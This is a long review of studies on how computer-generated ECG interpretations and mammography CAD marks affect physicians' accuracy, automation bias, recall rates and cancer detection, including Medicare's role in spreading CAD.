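Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995), in *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, ran a randomized trial with 40 family doctors and general internists around Minneapolis and St. Paul. Each doctor read ten ECGs with short case histories based on real visits. Half of the doctors got the computer's report with each ECG, and the other half got the same ECGs without it.

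The doctors with reports agreed with the patients' actual diagnoses more often than those without. Much of the benefit came from two cases in which the report mentioned an uncommon diagnosis that a doctor might not have thought of. Doctors with reports also spent 15 seconds (25 percent) less on each ECG. But when a report was wrong, they were more likely than the others to make the diagnosis it suggested. According to Lindow and colleagues, two of the ECGs had a wrong rhythm statement, which only 24 percent of the doctors corrected in one case and 10 percent in the other. If about twenty doctors saw each statement, those percentages represent roughly five doctors and two doctors.

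Some of those doctors would have got the rhythm wrong even without the computer's reading. Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error*, measured this directly. They had 30 residents, who are qualified doctors still in specialist training, read 23 ECGs split into two sets of equal difficulty. One group of residents saw the computer's reading only for the first set, and the other group saw it only for the second. Every resident therefore worked both with and without the computer, and none read the same ECG twice.

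When the computer's statement was wrong, the residents agreed with it 67.7 percent of the time if they could see it, and reached the same wrong conclusion on their own 34.6 percent of the time if they could not. The printed statement therefore accounted for 33.1 percentage points, or about half, of their agreement with wrong statements. That half was automation bias, and the rest were errors they would have made anyway. If the doctors in the Kronoberg patient-record study were like these residents, hiding the printout would have prevented only some of the 36 errors they accepted.

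Overall, the residents were still more accurate with the computer's readings (55.4 percent) than without them (48.9 percent). Lindow and colleagues report that correct readings raised the residents' accuracy from 53 to 68 percent, while incorrect readings lowered it from 57 to 48 percent. The average gain does not help patients whose ECGs the computer misreads, and it gives no reason to think the physician's check catches the computer's errors.

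Residents in this trial cannot have agreed with 67.7 percent of the wrong statements and also read 48 percent of the same statements correctly, because the two figures add up to more than 100 percent. The researchers must have scored agreement and accuracy in different units, perhaps one by single findings and the other by whole ECGs. Each comparison between residents with and without the computer reading is still valid.

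### One suggestion or four

*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (Novotny, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger experiment at the University Hospital in Brno, Czech Republic. Fifteen junior doctors training in cardiology and fifteen training in other specialties, such as oncology and gastroenterology, each read the same 100 ECGs three times. Two cardiologists scored the resulting 9,000 readings.

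The researchers removed the machine's text and supplied suggestions themselves. In one round, the doctors got no suggestions. In another, they got one suggestion per ECG and could confirm it or write their own diagnosis. The researchers deliberately made this suggestion wrong for half the ECGs. In the last round, all the doctors chose from four suggestions, exactly one of which was right. The rounds were four weeks apart. Half of the doctors started with the round without suggestions, and half started with the single-suggestion round.

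Cardiology trainees agreed with 30.7 percent of the wrong suggestions and the other trainees with 42.3 percent. The gap might be due to chance (p = 0.13), so the experiment does not establish that cardiology training helps doctors reject wrong suggestions. Both groups accepted close to 90 percent of the correct suggestions. The remaining 10 percent or so gives a rough idea of how often doctors wrongly override correct suggestions, which the patient-record studies left out. Some of the doctors who rejected a correct suggestion may have written an equally good diagnosis in other words.

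Novotny and colleagues found that the odds of a correct reading (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 1.40 times as high with no suggestion as with a single wrong one. They were 4.43 times as high with four suggestions and 10.87 times as high with a single correct one. A doctor who reads half of her ECGs correctly without help has odds of 1. A wrong suggestion would lower her odds to 1 / 1.40 = 0.71, or 42 percent correct. A correct one would raise them to 10.87 / 1.40 = 7.8, or 89 percent, and four suggestions would raise them to 4.43 / 1.40 = 3.2, or 76 percent.

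The good result with four suggestions can be partly explained by the right answer always being on the list. A doctor who guessed blindly would score 25 percent, and one who could exclude two of the options would score 50. This explanation is simpler than that of Novotny and colleagues, who think a single suggestion anchors the reader, while a list makes her compare the possibilities. A real program could not be guaranteed to include the right answer. The doctors were also seeing each ECG for the third time. Novotny and colleagues acknowledge both problems, though they doubt that practice explains much, since the doctors got no feedback and had weeks between rounds.

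These trainees followed wrong suggestions far less often than Tsai's residents or Hillson's doctors did. One possible reason is that half of the single suggestions were wrong, a much higher share than with a real machine, and readers who keep seeing bad advice become suspicious of it. Another is that researchers attached the false diagnoses to ordinary tracings, where they are easier to reject. A real program makes errors on tracings that are hard to read, such as a normal rhythm with extra beats and faint P waves, and a doctor may be inclined to make the same mistake. For both reasons, ordinary practice is probably closer to Tsai's figure than to Novotny's.

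The doctors in Brno also rated their confidence in each reading from 1 to 10. Their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. For the cardiology trainees, the correlation was 0.21 without suggestions and 0.12 with wrong ones, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The cardiology trainees also remained more confident than the other trainees when their readings were dangerously wrong. A rule that physicians seek a second opinion when unsure would therefore miss many of the errors.

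### Treatment can change when the reading does not

All of these studies count an error as corrected or avoided when the physician writes the right diagnosis. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, found that this method can miss some of the harm caused by a wrong computer reading.

Researchers presented a patient with chest pain to 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine at teaching conferences. Each resident drew a handout with the ECG from a concealed stack. Some handouts had no computer reading, and others had one that falsely reported acute ischemia. According to Little White Coats' *Article review* (2010), a physician's blog post about the study, the patient had pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart that can imitate a heart attack on an ECG. His coronary arteries were normal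 on examination. The residents wrote down their interpretation of the ECG and then chose a treatment.

The false statement did not detectably change how the residents interpreted the ECG, but it did affect the treatment they recommended. Of the residents who saw it, 30 percent recommended revascularization, a procedure to reopen a blocked artery, compared with 10 percent of those who did not. Even among residents who had themselves diagnosed ischemia, 54 percent recommended the procedure with the false statement and 25 percent without it.

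A plausible explanation is that the printout worked as a second opinion. A resident who suspected ischemia might order more tests on her own judgment alone, but feel justified in sending the patient for a procedure if the printout also indicated ischemia. Her written interpretation would be the same either way, so a researcher who compared only the readings, as most studies of overreading do, would conclude that the printout had not influenced her.

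The experiment used a single ECG and about fifty residents in each group, so it could have been too small to detect a modest effect on interpretation. The residents also chose treatments only on paper, whereas in a real hospital they would have to persuade a cardiologist before any procedure on the patient's arteries. The result is still a good reason to treat correction rates as an incomplete measure, since physicians may discount a false statement in the report they sign and yet act a little more aggressively because of it.

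### How large the average benefit is

The largest experiment had the most favorable result. In *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (2023), Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues tested 892 people in several countries, including nurses, medical students, residents, primary care physicians and cardiologists in training. Each person read 30 ECGs, each with a short clinical statement, and then read the same 30 in a new order with the computer's report added. Accuracy rose by 15.1 percent (apparently percentage points), and the time per ECG fell by 52 seconds. Every group improved, medical students the most (19.9 percent) and cardiologists in training the least (10.9 percent).

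The order of the two phases is a serious weakness. All participants read the ECGs first without the report and then with it, so by the second reading they had already studied every tracing and clinical statement. Some of the gain could therefore be due to practice. The study could have measured how much by having a control group read the 30 ECGs twice without any report, or by starting half of the participants with the reports, as Novotny and colleagues did.

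Other trials suggest that the order may have inflated the result. Tsai's residents, who did not reread their ECGs, gained 6.5 percentage points from the computer, less than half as much. Hillson's doctors, who also saw each ECG once, saved 15 seconds rather than 52. The comparison is rough, because the programs, ECGs and readers all differed, and reports that were right more often would help more. Trials without this flaw also found an average benefit, so only the size of the effect is in doubt.

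GE HealthCare promotes the study and has a commercial interest in the result because it sells ECG software. In GE HealthCare's *When—and where—can ECG algorithms help humans?*, Kashou describes these programs as a safety net that can detect oversights. That may well be true for the people he tested, but none of them was a practicing cardiologist, so the study cannot show how the printout affects the experts who sign most hospital reports. The average over all 30 ECGs also does not show how participants did on those where the printout was wrong.

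Martínez-Losas, Higueras and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of Computerized Interpretation of an Electrocardiogram Reading*, compared diagnoses made with a correct automated reading to diagnoses made without one. The odds of a right diagnosis were 2.09 times as high with the reading. For a doctor who is right half the time alone, this would mean being right about 68 percent of the time. Because the comparison included only correct readings, the result reflects the benefit of a machine that never makes a mistake.

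The evidence for cardiologists is thinner and somewhat mixed. Brailer, Kroch and Pauly (1997), in *The impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making*, had 22 cardiologists each read 40 matched pairs of ECGs, with a computer reading on only one ECG in each pair. Lindow and colleagues cite this study and Hillson's trial as evidence that the computer saves time. According to a literature summary on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, automated readings made fully trained cardiologists less accurate because they left the computer's errors uncorrected.

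An older experiment found nearly the opposite problem, with readers scoring lower than they would have by copying the program. In *The impact of an ECG computer analysis program on the cardiologist's interpretation* (1983), nine readers interpreted the ECGs of 180 patients whose diagnoses were known from other evidence. They were right 54 percent of the time on their own and 62 percent after seeing the report of a probability-based Veterans Administration program. The program alone was right 76 percent of the time.

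Some of this gap comes from the scoring, which penalized cautious readers by counting only statements they had made with high probability. It also used clinical diagnoses as the standard, and probability-based programs do particularly well by that standard. The gap still suggests that physicians don't simply believe the machine. The same reader can accept false statements that look plausible and reject true ones that she cannot see in the tracing.

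### Whether knowing the patient makes the difference

Anh and colleagues thought the two groups of cardiologists differed because those who treated the patient knew the patient and those who only overread the ECG did not. This explanation is appealing because a doctor who has felt a regular pulse has good reason to doubt a printout that reports atrial fibrillation. If it is right, hospitals could improve overreading by giving the overreader the patient's history.

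The two groups had roughly the same training, since both were cardiologists, and they read misdiagnosed ECGs from the same collection. But the treating cardiologist has other advantages besides knowing the patient. She can repeat the ECG or watch the patient on a monitor, and she may spend several minutes on a tracing that an overreader passes in seconds. She is also about to prescribe a drug based on the tracing, which gives her more reason to read it carefully. Researchers cannot use physicians' records to separate these influences, and the patients whom cardiologists treat may differ from other patients.

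The Swedish results count against the simplest form of the explanation. The primary care doctors saw their patients in person, and about half of the misread ECGs came from scheduled visits for conditions such as high blood pressure or diabetes. Only 3 percent of the patients had come because of palpitations, so symptoms rarely made atrial fibrillation seem likely. The doctors still accepted 47 percent of the errors, so knowing the patient evidently helps little if the doctor cannot judge the tracing.

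In nine of the Swedish cases, someone consulted a cardiologist, and the error was corrected every time. The cardiologists presumably knew the patients no better than an ordinary overreader does, but each was answering a specific question about a single ECG from a colleague who may already have had doubts. Nine cases are few, but they suggest that experts do better when asked whether a particular patient really has atrial fibrillation than when working through a pile of reports.

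Written case histories did little to protect doctors from wrong computer statements in the experiments. Hillson's doctors had one with every ECG and still missed most of the wrong rhythm statements. Southern and Arnsten's residents had heard about the patient beforehand, and the printout still swayed their choice of treatment. Doctors learn less from a written paragraph than from examining the patient, but a paragraph is similar to what a hospital could realistically attach to an ECG in the overreader's queue.

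Clinical information can also mislead physicians. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* (2023) compared ECG readings before and after physicians received facts about the patient. The information helped on balance, but it also introduced new mistakes. Cardiologists gained an average of 9.4 correct answers and 7.2 wrong ones, about three-quarters as many. Physicians in training gained 6.9 correct and 4.0 wrong. A reader who expects a finding because of the patient's history is more likely to see it. If a patient complains of palpitations, for example, a false "atrial fibrillation" statement would be more believable.

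None of these researchers ran a direct test, which would give cardiologists the same wrongly labeled ECGs with and without the patient's chart, and the same time for both. On the available evidence, Anh's explanation is probably half right: the reader needs both the skill to judge the tracing and a reason to question it, and contact with the patient is one way to get that reason.

Lindow and colleagues propose a safeguard that would supply both. In Sweden, every patient who starts anticoagulants is supervised by a specialized service, which already caught some of the false diagnoses among the twelve patients. Lindow and colleagues suggest that physicians there with strong ECG skills reread the ECG behind each prescription. They would need to review only the ECGs used to justify starting an anticoagulant, rather than all 15,799 that the region's health centers recorded in those six months.

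## How CAD marks were used and what happened to screening results

Mammography CAD was meant to catch cancers a radiologist had missed. In the largest early study, it helped radiologists find almost a fifth more cancers. Most American clinics then adopted the software, but studies of hundreds of thousands of women found no comparable gain.

### Reading first, marks second

The radiologist decides whether to recall the woman before switching on the CAD marks. According to Nover and colleagues, the FDA requires this order for digital mammograms too. The software generally uses one symbol for specks of calcium and another for masses and distorted tissue. If a mark leads the radiologist to notice something suspicious she had overlooked, she recalls the woman after all.

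Radiologists may use CAD marks to add recalls, but not to cancel them. Suppose a radiologist has decided to recall a woman because of a faint mass in the left breast, and the software marks only some calcium in the right. The radiologist may dismiss the calcium as harmless, but the mass still needs investigating.

The rule against dismissing a finding because CAD did not mark it matters most for masses. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a Swedish review by Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), reported that CAD's sensitivity was 98 to 99 percent for cancers that appear as microcalcifications, but 75 to 89 percent, and sometimes as low as 50 percent, for other cancers. Only 15 to 20 percent of the cancers found at screening appear as microcalcifications, so the lower figures apply to most of them, and a missing mark is weak evidence that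 a suspicious mass is harmless.

In a study described by Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019) in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, five radiologists read 267 cases. Checking the CAD marks added an average of 23 seconds (19 percent) to each reading and changed the radiologist's conclusion in five cases.

### How few marks lie on a cancer

Azavedo and colleagues give an average of two false marks per examination. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 women, five of whom have breast cancer. The software puts about 2,000 marks on harmless tissue. If it also marks all five cancers, once each, the share of marks that lie on a cancer is

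5 / (5 + 2,000) = 0.25 percent,

or one true mark for every 400 false ones.

Even this overstates how often a mark is useful, because the radiologist would have found most of the five cancers on her own. If she finds four without CAD, only one mark in about 2,000 can change the outcome for a woman with cancer. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) similarly estimated in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that, even on the most optimistic view of CAD, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each additional cancer found.

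False marks also appear on most healthy women's mammograms. Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval*, ran a CAD program on 120 mammograms and got 340 marks, or 2.8 per case. The program marked the mammograms of 73 of the 89 women without cancer (82 percent). At that rate, a clinic that recalled every woman with a mark would recall about 816 of the 995 healthy women in the example.

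Radiologists therefore reject nearly all the marks. In one study that Nover and colleagues cite, they rejected 97.4 percent. At that rate, the radiologist in the example would keep about 52 of the 2,005 marks, many of them presumably on spots she had already noticed. If she rejected marks at random, she would have a 2.6 percent chance of keeping the one useful mark. CAD can only help if she is much more likely than that to recognize a cancer once a mark has made her look at it.

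### The early case for CAD

The 97.4 percent figure comes from Freer and Ulissey's *Screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2001), which was also the main evidence in CAD's favor. The study covered 12,860 women at a community breast center. For each mammogram, the radiologist recorded a decision without CAD, looked at the marks and then recorded a second decision. With CAD, cancer detections rose by 19.5 percent, and the recall rate rose from 6.5 to 7.7 percent.

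Radiologists found 41 of the 49 cancers unaided, and the marks led them to the other eight. The marks also led to about 154 additional recalls, or 19 for each additional cancer, similar to the roughly 20 recalls per cancer when the radiologists read unaided. The share of biopsies that found cancer stayed at 38 percent, and the share of cancers at an early stage rose from 73 to 78 percent. Freer, who directed a breast clinic in Plano, Texas, told a radiology conference that no other new method had raised his detection rate by 20 percent at one time, CancerNetwork reported.

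The same counts show the danger of dismissing a finding because the software did not mark it. The software marked 40 of the 49 cancers, including all eight that radiologists had overlooked but only 32 of the 41 they had found themselves. If the radiologists had dismissed every unmarked finding, they would have missed the other nine, one more than the software helped them find.

Eight cancers is a small number, and because of chance the true gain could be anywhere from under 10 percent to almost 40 percent. The design also favored CAD. If radiologists follow the rules, the second decision can only add cancers. Every cancer a radiologist noticed on the second look counted as a success for the marks, although she might have found some by looking again without them. A radiologist who knows that the software will check her may also search less carefully the first time, which would make the unaided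 result worse. Morton, Whaley and colleagues (2006), in *Screening mammograms*, used the same reading order for 21,349 mammograms, so their larger sample does not remove these design problems.

Ciatto and colleagues tested CAD under more artificial conditions. They mixed 89 mammograms from healthy women with 31 that radiologists in Florence had read as negative, from women who developed an interval cancer within two years. Nineteen radiologists read the set without CAD, then with it one to two weeks later. Sensitivity rose from 32.2 to 42.1 percent, and the share of healthy women recalled rose from 16.9 to 23.9 percent.

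Ciatto and colleagues then estimated what this ten-point gain would mean in real screening, and the answer was less than one point. Out of 1,000 cancers in the Florence program, screening found about 750 and missed 250. On review, about 30 of the missed cancers had been clearly visible, 65 had shown minimal signs, and 155 had shown nothing. In the experiment, CAD raised sensitivity by 12.4 points for clearly visible cancers and 8.4 points for those with minimal signs, so it would recover

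(30 × 0.124) + (65 × 0.084) = 9 cancers in 1,000.

That is far below the roughly 80 in 1,000 that the manufacturer's studies of the ImageChecker had suggested. In Florence, only about 30 were clearly visible on review, and the radiologists still missed many of these with the CAD marks displayed.

### What happened in American clinics

Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, led two large studies of CAD in ordinary practice. Both used records from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, which links mammograms to cancer registries, so the researchers could see which women developed cancer after a negative screen. The first study, covering 1998 to 2002, found that CAD made radiologists' readings less accurate overall, according to the 2023 review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

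That study, published in 2007, followed 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities began using the ImageChecker during the study period. Their recall rate then rose from 10.1 to 13.2 percent, and their specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent. Biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, and cancers detected rose from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000.

Sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 percent, but the increase could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.32). Only 156 women had a cancer diagnosis within a year of a mammogram read with CAD. Fenton's team calculated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms to measure the effect on sensitivity reliably. The rise in recalls was much more certain, because recalls are far more common than cancers.

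The second study, *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (Fenton, Abraham and colleagues, 2011), was larger, covering 684,956 women and more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 90 facilities in seven states between 1998 and 2006, according to MDedge's *CAD software does not improve mammogram accuracy*. Specificity was again lower with CAD because radiologists recalled more healthy women, and sensitivity was no higher. Invasive cancers found with CAD were no smaller, no earlier in stage and no less likely to have reached the lymph nodes.

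Critics could object that these studies tested old software on scanned film while radiologists were still learning to use it. Lehman and colleagues addressed this by studying digital mammograms taken from 2003 to 2009, covering 323,973 women and 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. Radiologists read 495,818 of the mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it, and 3,159 women were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

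| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Recall rate | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 mammograms | 0.76 | 0.62 |

All of these differences could be due to chance. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the result, so inexperience with the software does not explain it. Unlike Fenton's studies, this one found no increase in recalls, perhaps because radiologists had learned to dismiss more of the marks.

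Lehman and colleagues' most worrying result came from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3 percent with CAD and 89.6 percent without it, a statistically significant difference. Comparing each radiologist's own results with and without CAD removes differences in skill between radiologists. But these radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include about 225 cancers at the study's average rate, so the six-point gap corresponds to about 14 cancers. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis, but they note that radiologists in an earlier experiment were less likely to report a visible cancer when the software had not marked it.

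### One reader with CAD or two readers without it

Most European screening programs use double reading, but many did not have enough radiologists to do it comfortably. They wanted to know whether CAD could replace the second reader.

The main test was CADET II, a British trial that Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) published as *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*. It randomly assigned 31,057 women to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both. Health Imaging's report *NEJM: Single CAD reading could replace double mammo readings* gives the ratio as 1 to 1 to 28, at three centers in England. Nearly all the women had both kinds of reading, so the trial mainly compared two decisions about the same mammogram.

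Among the 28,204 women whose mammograms the researchers could compare, double reading found 7.06 cancers per 1,000 women (about 199 in total), and one reader with CAD found 7.02 (about 198). Both methods found 170 of the same cancers, while 29 were found only by double reading and 28 only by one reader with CAD. One reader with CAD recalled 3.9 percent of women and two readers recalled 3.4 percent, so replacing the second reader with CAD would mean five more recalls per 1,000 women.

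CADET II had no group in which a single reader worked without CAD, so it could not directly measure what CAD added. It therefore tested a different question from the American studies, although it is sometimes taken to contradict them. It does support CAD indirectly. Cardiovascular Business reports in *Radiology: Mammo CAD, double reading each have advantages* that adding a second reader finds 4 to 13 percent more cancers. If CAD can replace that reader, it probably provides a similar gain, at least for readers like those in the trial, who all had at least six years' experience and read more than 5,000 mammograms a year.

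Azavedo and colleagues searched for every study that compared one reader using CAD with two readers in real screening, and found only four worth including. They rated CADET II as moderate in quality and the other three as low. One reason for the moderate rating was incomplete follow-up, which probably made both methods look more sensitive than they were. The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say whether one reader with CAD was as accurate as two.

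Masud and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing the second reader with CAD in Britain would cost an additional £227 per 1,000 women in busy screening units and £590 in small ones. The equipment, training and extra tests for recalled women would cost more than the program would save on readers.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the main studies. The Freer and Ulissey rates are calculated from 41 and 49 cancers among 12,860 women. Gromet's American study, published in 2008, covered 231,221 mammograms.

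| Study | CAD compared with | Cancers found per 1,000, without and with CAD | Recall rate, without and with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freer and Ulissey | The same reader, moments earlier | 3.2 and 3.8 | 6.5% and 7.7% |
| Fenton's first study | The same clinics before they had CAD | 4.15 and 4.20 | 10.1% and 13.2% |
| Lehman and colleagues | Other mammograms read without CAD | 4.1 and 4.1 | 9.1% and 8.7% |
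| Gilbert and colleagues | Two readers, same mammograms | 7.06 and 7.02 | 3.4% and 3.9% |
| Gromet | Two readers, other mammograms | 4.46 and 4.2 | 11.9% and 10.6% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. A study that compares a radiologist's readings just before and after she sees the CAD marks keeps the woman, the image and the reader the same, but it cannot detect whether having CAD makes her first search less careful. Fenton and Lehman compared mammograms read with CAD to mammograms read without it, so their results include any such loss of care, but the women and clinics may also differ. In Lehman's study, 73 percent of the mammograms read with CAD came from women whose last mammogram was a year earlier, compared with 57.5 percent of those read without it. Cancers in recently screened women have had less time to grow and are harder to see. Lehman and colleagues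 adjusted for this, but they could not rule out that radiologists had used CAD more often on difficult mammograms.

A randomized trial of single reading with and without CAD would have given better evidence of CAD's effect on screening results than any of these studies. CADET II was randomized but compared one reader using CAD with two readers, and the studies that compared reading with and without CAD were observational.

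Whether a study used film or digital images seems to matter less. CADET II and Gromet's study both used scanned film, and their results favored CAD more than those of Lehman's digital study. If poor scans had limited the software's performance, we would expect the opposite.

Researchers also measured success in different ways. Freer and Ulissey reported a relative increase in cancers found, which is a larger number than the corresponding change in sensitivity. If a radiologist starts with a sensitivity of 80 percent, finding 19.5 percent more cancers would raise it by 15.6 percentage points, to 95.6 percent. Fenton's first study measured sensitivity directly and found an increase of 3.6 percentage points. Ciatto and colleagues assumed that radiologists followed the rule against dropping a finding because CAD had not marked it. When a radiologist reported a cancer unaided but not in the later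 reading with CAD, they still counted it as found with CAD. Their result therefore describes the benefit if radiologists always follow that rule.

### What CAD's defenders could reply

Levman (2013) reviewed how clinical studies of CAD had measured sensitivity. To calculate sensitivity, researchers need to know how many cancers the radiologist missed, and they usually count only those found within a year. CAD's defenders reasonably complain that this method doesn't count a slow-growing cancer as a miss if it surfaces after three years.

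Suppose ten women have cancers visible on their mammograms. Without CAD, the radiologist finds eight. Of the two she misses, one is diagnosed within a year and the other, which grows slowly, is diagnosed much later. Only the first counts as a miss, so her measured sensitivity is 8 out of 9, or 89 percent. With CAD, she also finds the slow-growing cancer, and her measured sensitivity is 9 out of 10, or 90 percent. She finds one-eighth more cancers, but her measured sensitivity rises by only one point.

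The number of cancers found per 1,000 women avoids this problem, but it can fail to show that cancers are being found earlier. Suppose CAD lets radiologists find cancers one screening round earlier. The detection rate would jump in the first year because they would find both the usual cancers and some of the next round's. After that, it would fall back toward the rate at which new cancers develop. A clinic that had used CAD for years could therefore have the same detection rate as one without it, even if it was still finding cancers earlier.

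If that were happening, clinics with CAD should have fewer interval cancers and smaller tumors. Lehman and colleagues found slightly more interval cancers with CAD, although the difference could be due to chance, and Fenton's second study found no difference in the size or stage of invasive tumors. One result that supports the defenders comes from *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection*, a study of Medicare patients aged 67 to 89 by Fenton, Xing and colleagues (2013). According to Masud and colleagues' summary, CAD did not change how many women were diagnosed with invasive cancer, but more of the invasive cancers were at an early stage. Another study of Medicare patients found no clinically significant change in stage.

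Gromet's study also gives the defenders some support. Imaging Technology News (2008) reported that, compared with the first of the two readers alone, a single reader with CAD had higher sensitivity and only slightly more recalls. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008) conceded in a commentary, *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, that the software needed better design, but they expected it to become increasingly important.

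The findings conflict less than they appear to. The uncertainty range for Lehman's estimate ran from about 16 percent fewer cancers found with CAD to 15 percent more. That is hard to reconcile with a 20 percent gain, but equally compatible with a small loss and with a 5 percent gain, which would mean one more cancer found for every 5,000 women. On this evidence, CAD in ordinary practice probably changed the number of cancers found very little, and in its early years it caused a substantial number of unnecessary recalls.

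### What "no improvement" covers

Lehman and colleagues studied the accuracy of screening in American clinics and found that CAD brought no benefit in sensitivity, specificity, recalls or interval cancers, either overall or in any group of women they examined by age, breast density, menopausal status or time since the last mammogram. Their conclusion applies to the CAD programs of that period, not to newer software such as the system in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study of 461,818 women.

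Radiologists using CAD did find more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. Lehman and colleagues report 1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.9 without it. Radiologists did not find more invasive cancers with CAD, at 2.9 per 1,000 compared with 3.0 without it. This fits the software's strength in detecting microcalcifications, which are often the only visible sign of DCIS.

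Whether finding more DCIS helps women is uncertain. Early removal could save lives when the DCIS would have become invasive, but women whose DCIS would never have caused trouble undergo unnecessary surgery or radiation. If a study counts every case of DCIS as a cancer found, both kinds count as successes.

None of these studies measured whether CAD prevented deaths. Azavedo and colleagues found no randomized trial that compared survival after double reading and after single reading with CAD, so researchers relied on detection and recall rates. Fenton's team suspected that CAD had little or no effect on deaths, because preventing them probably depends on finding invasive cancers earlier, and tumor stage had not changed with CAD. This inference would be weaker if CAD caused the earlier stages seen in the 2013 Medicare study. A trial that measured deaths would have to be very large, because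 1,000 mammograms contain only about five cancers.

### How Medicare's payment spread CAD

Clinics bought CAD long before anyone knew how it performed in ordinary practice. In 2001, three years after the FDA approved it, radiologists used it for less than 5 percent of American screening mammograms. Congress had by then required Medicare to cover CAD, and Medicare increased its payment in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used CAD for 74 percent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Mun and colleagues attribute the higher payment to a shortage of radiologists caused by low fees for reading mammograms.

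The fee for CAD was small, but mammograms were very common. In 2015 Medicare paid about $7 for CAD on each mammogram, and many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman and colleagues estimated the total cost at over $400 million a year. Medicare's share was modest, at $33.7 million for screening in 2008.

Doctors' offices and hospitals seem to have responded to the payments for CAD. In 2008, private offices used it for 81 percent of screening mammograms and hospitals for 70 percent. Insurers did not pay for a second human reader, and in a survey of 257 radiologists, 72 percent said they did not use double reading for screening. Yet 74 percent believed that double reading improved cancer detection, compared with 55 percent for CAD. Many radiologists were using the method they considered less effective. The payment rules are the most obvious reason, although double reading also takes up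 another radiologist's time.

The negative studies had little effect on use. In telephone surveys of clinics with digital mammography, 91.4 percent used CAD in 2008 and 92.3 percent used it in 2016, when both of Fenton's large studies and Lehman's had already appeared. In a 2015 commentary that MDedge published in adapted form, Fenton called on Congress to end Medicare's coverage of CAD. Separate payment ended in 2017, when new billing codes made CAD part of the mammogram, so clinics could still use the software but no longer earned extra for it.

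## How wrong or missing marks change what readers see

CAD may have failed to improve screening in American clinics because the software was poor, or because radiologists read differently once they had it. Researchers can test the second explanation by choosing mammograms on which the software is wrong and comparing what readers decide with and without its marks.

A reader may recall a healthy woman because of a false mark, or clear a woman who has cancer because the software didn't mark it. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues call these errors of commission and omission in their handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, borrowing the terms from research on pilots in a flight simulator. A false recall causes anxiety and sometimes a needless biopsy. A missed cancer is usually worse, because it can keep growing until the next screen.

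### Cancers that the software failed to mark

The same group ran the best-known experiment on errors of omission. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British readers 60 mammograms with the CAD output. The readers were 12 radiologists, seven radiographers trained to read mammograms, and a breast clinician. Thirty of the mammograms showed cancer, and the researchers chose the set so that the ImageChecker had marked only 10 of these cancers correctly. It had marked only the wrong places on 11 of the other cancer cases and nothing on the remaining nine.

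The readers recalled only 52 percent of the women with cancer. To find out whether the missing marks had misled them or the cancers were unusually hard to see, the researchers showed the same mammograms without marks to 19 other readers, who recalled 68 percent of these women.

| Mammograms | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
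| 11 cancers, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy women, false marks | 8% | 13% |
| 18 healthy women, no marks | 6% | 12% |

The gap was widest, at 25 percentage points, for the cancers without marks. But the readers without CAD recalled more women in every row, including healthy ones, so they may have been more willing to recall women in general. The gap was nine points for correctly marked cancers, where a missing mark cannot be the cause. If nine points is roughly the underlying difference between the groups, missing marks account for about 16 of the 25 points. Random assignment would have dealt with this problem, but the researchers planned the comparison only after seeing the first group's results.

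Some of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms. Six senior readers reviewed the images knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers excluded six cancers as undetectable based on their comments. The gap persisted among the remaining unmarked cancers, where readers with CAD recalled 33 percent and readers without it recalled 54 percent.

The test also differed greatly from screening, where about five women in 1,000 have cancer and the software marks most of the cancers. All 20 readers with CAD had used it in an earlier trial, in which it did much better, and nobody warned them that it would now miss two-thirds of the cancers. Ten later answered a questionnaire, and four of those thought CAD had missed no larger a share of the cancers than before. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when readers trust software that has become worse, and it probably exaggerates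 the effect in a clinic.

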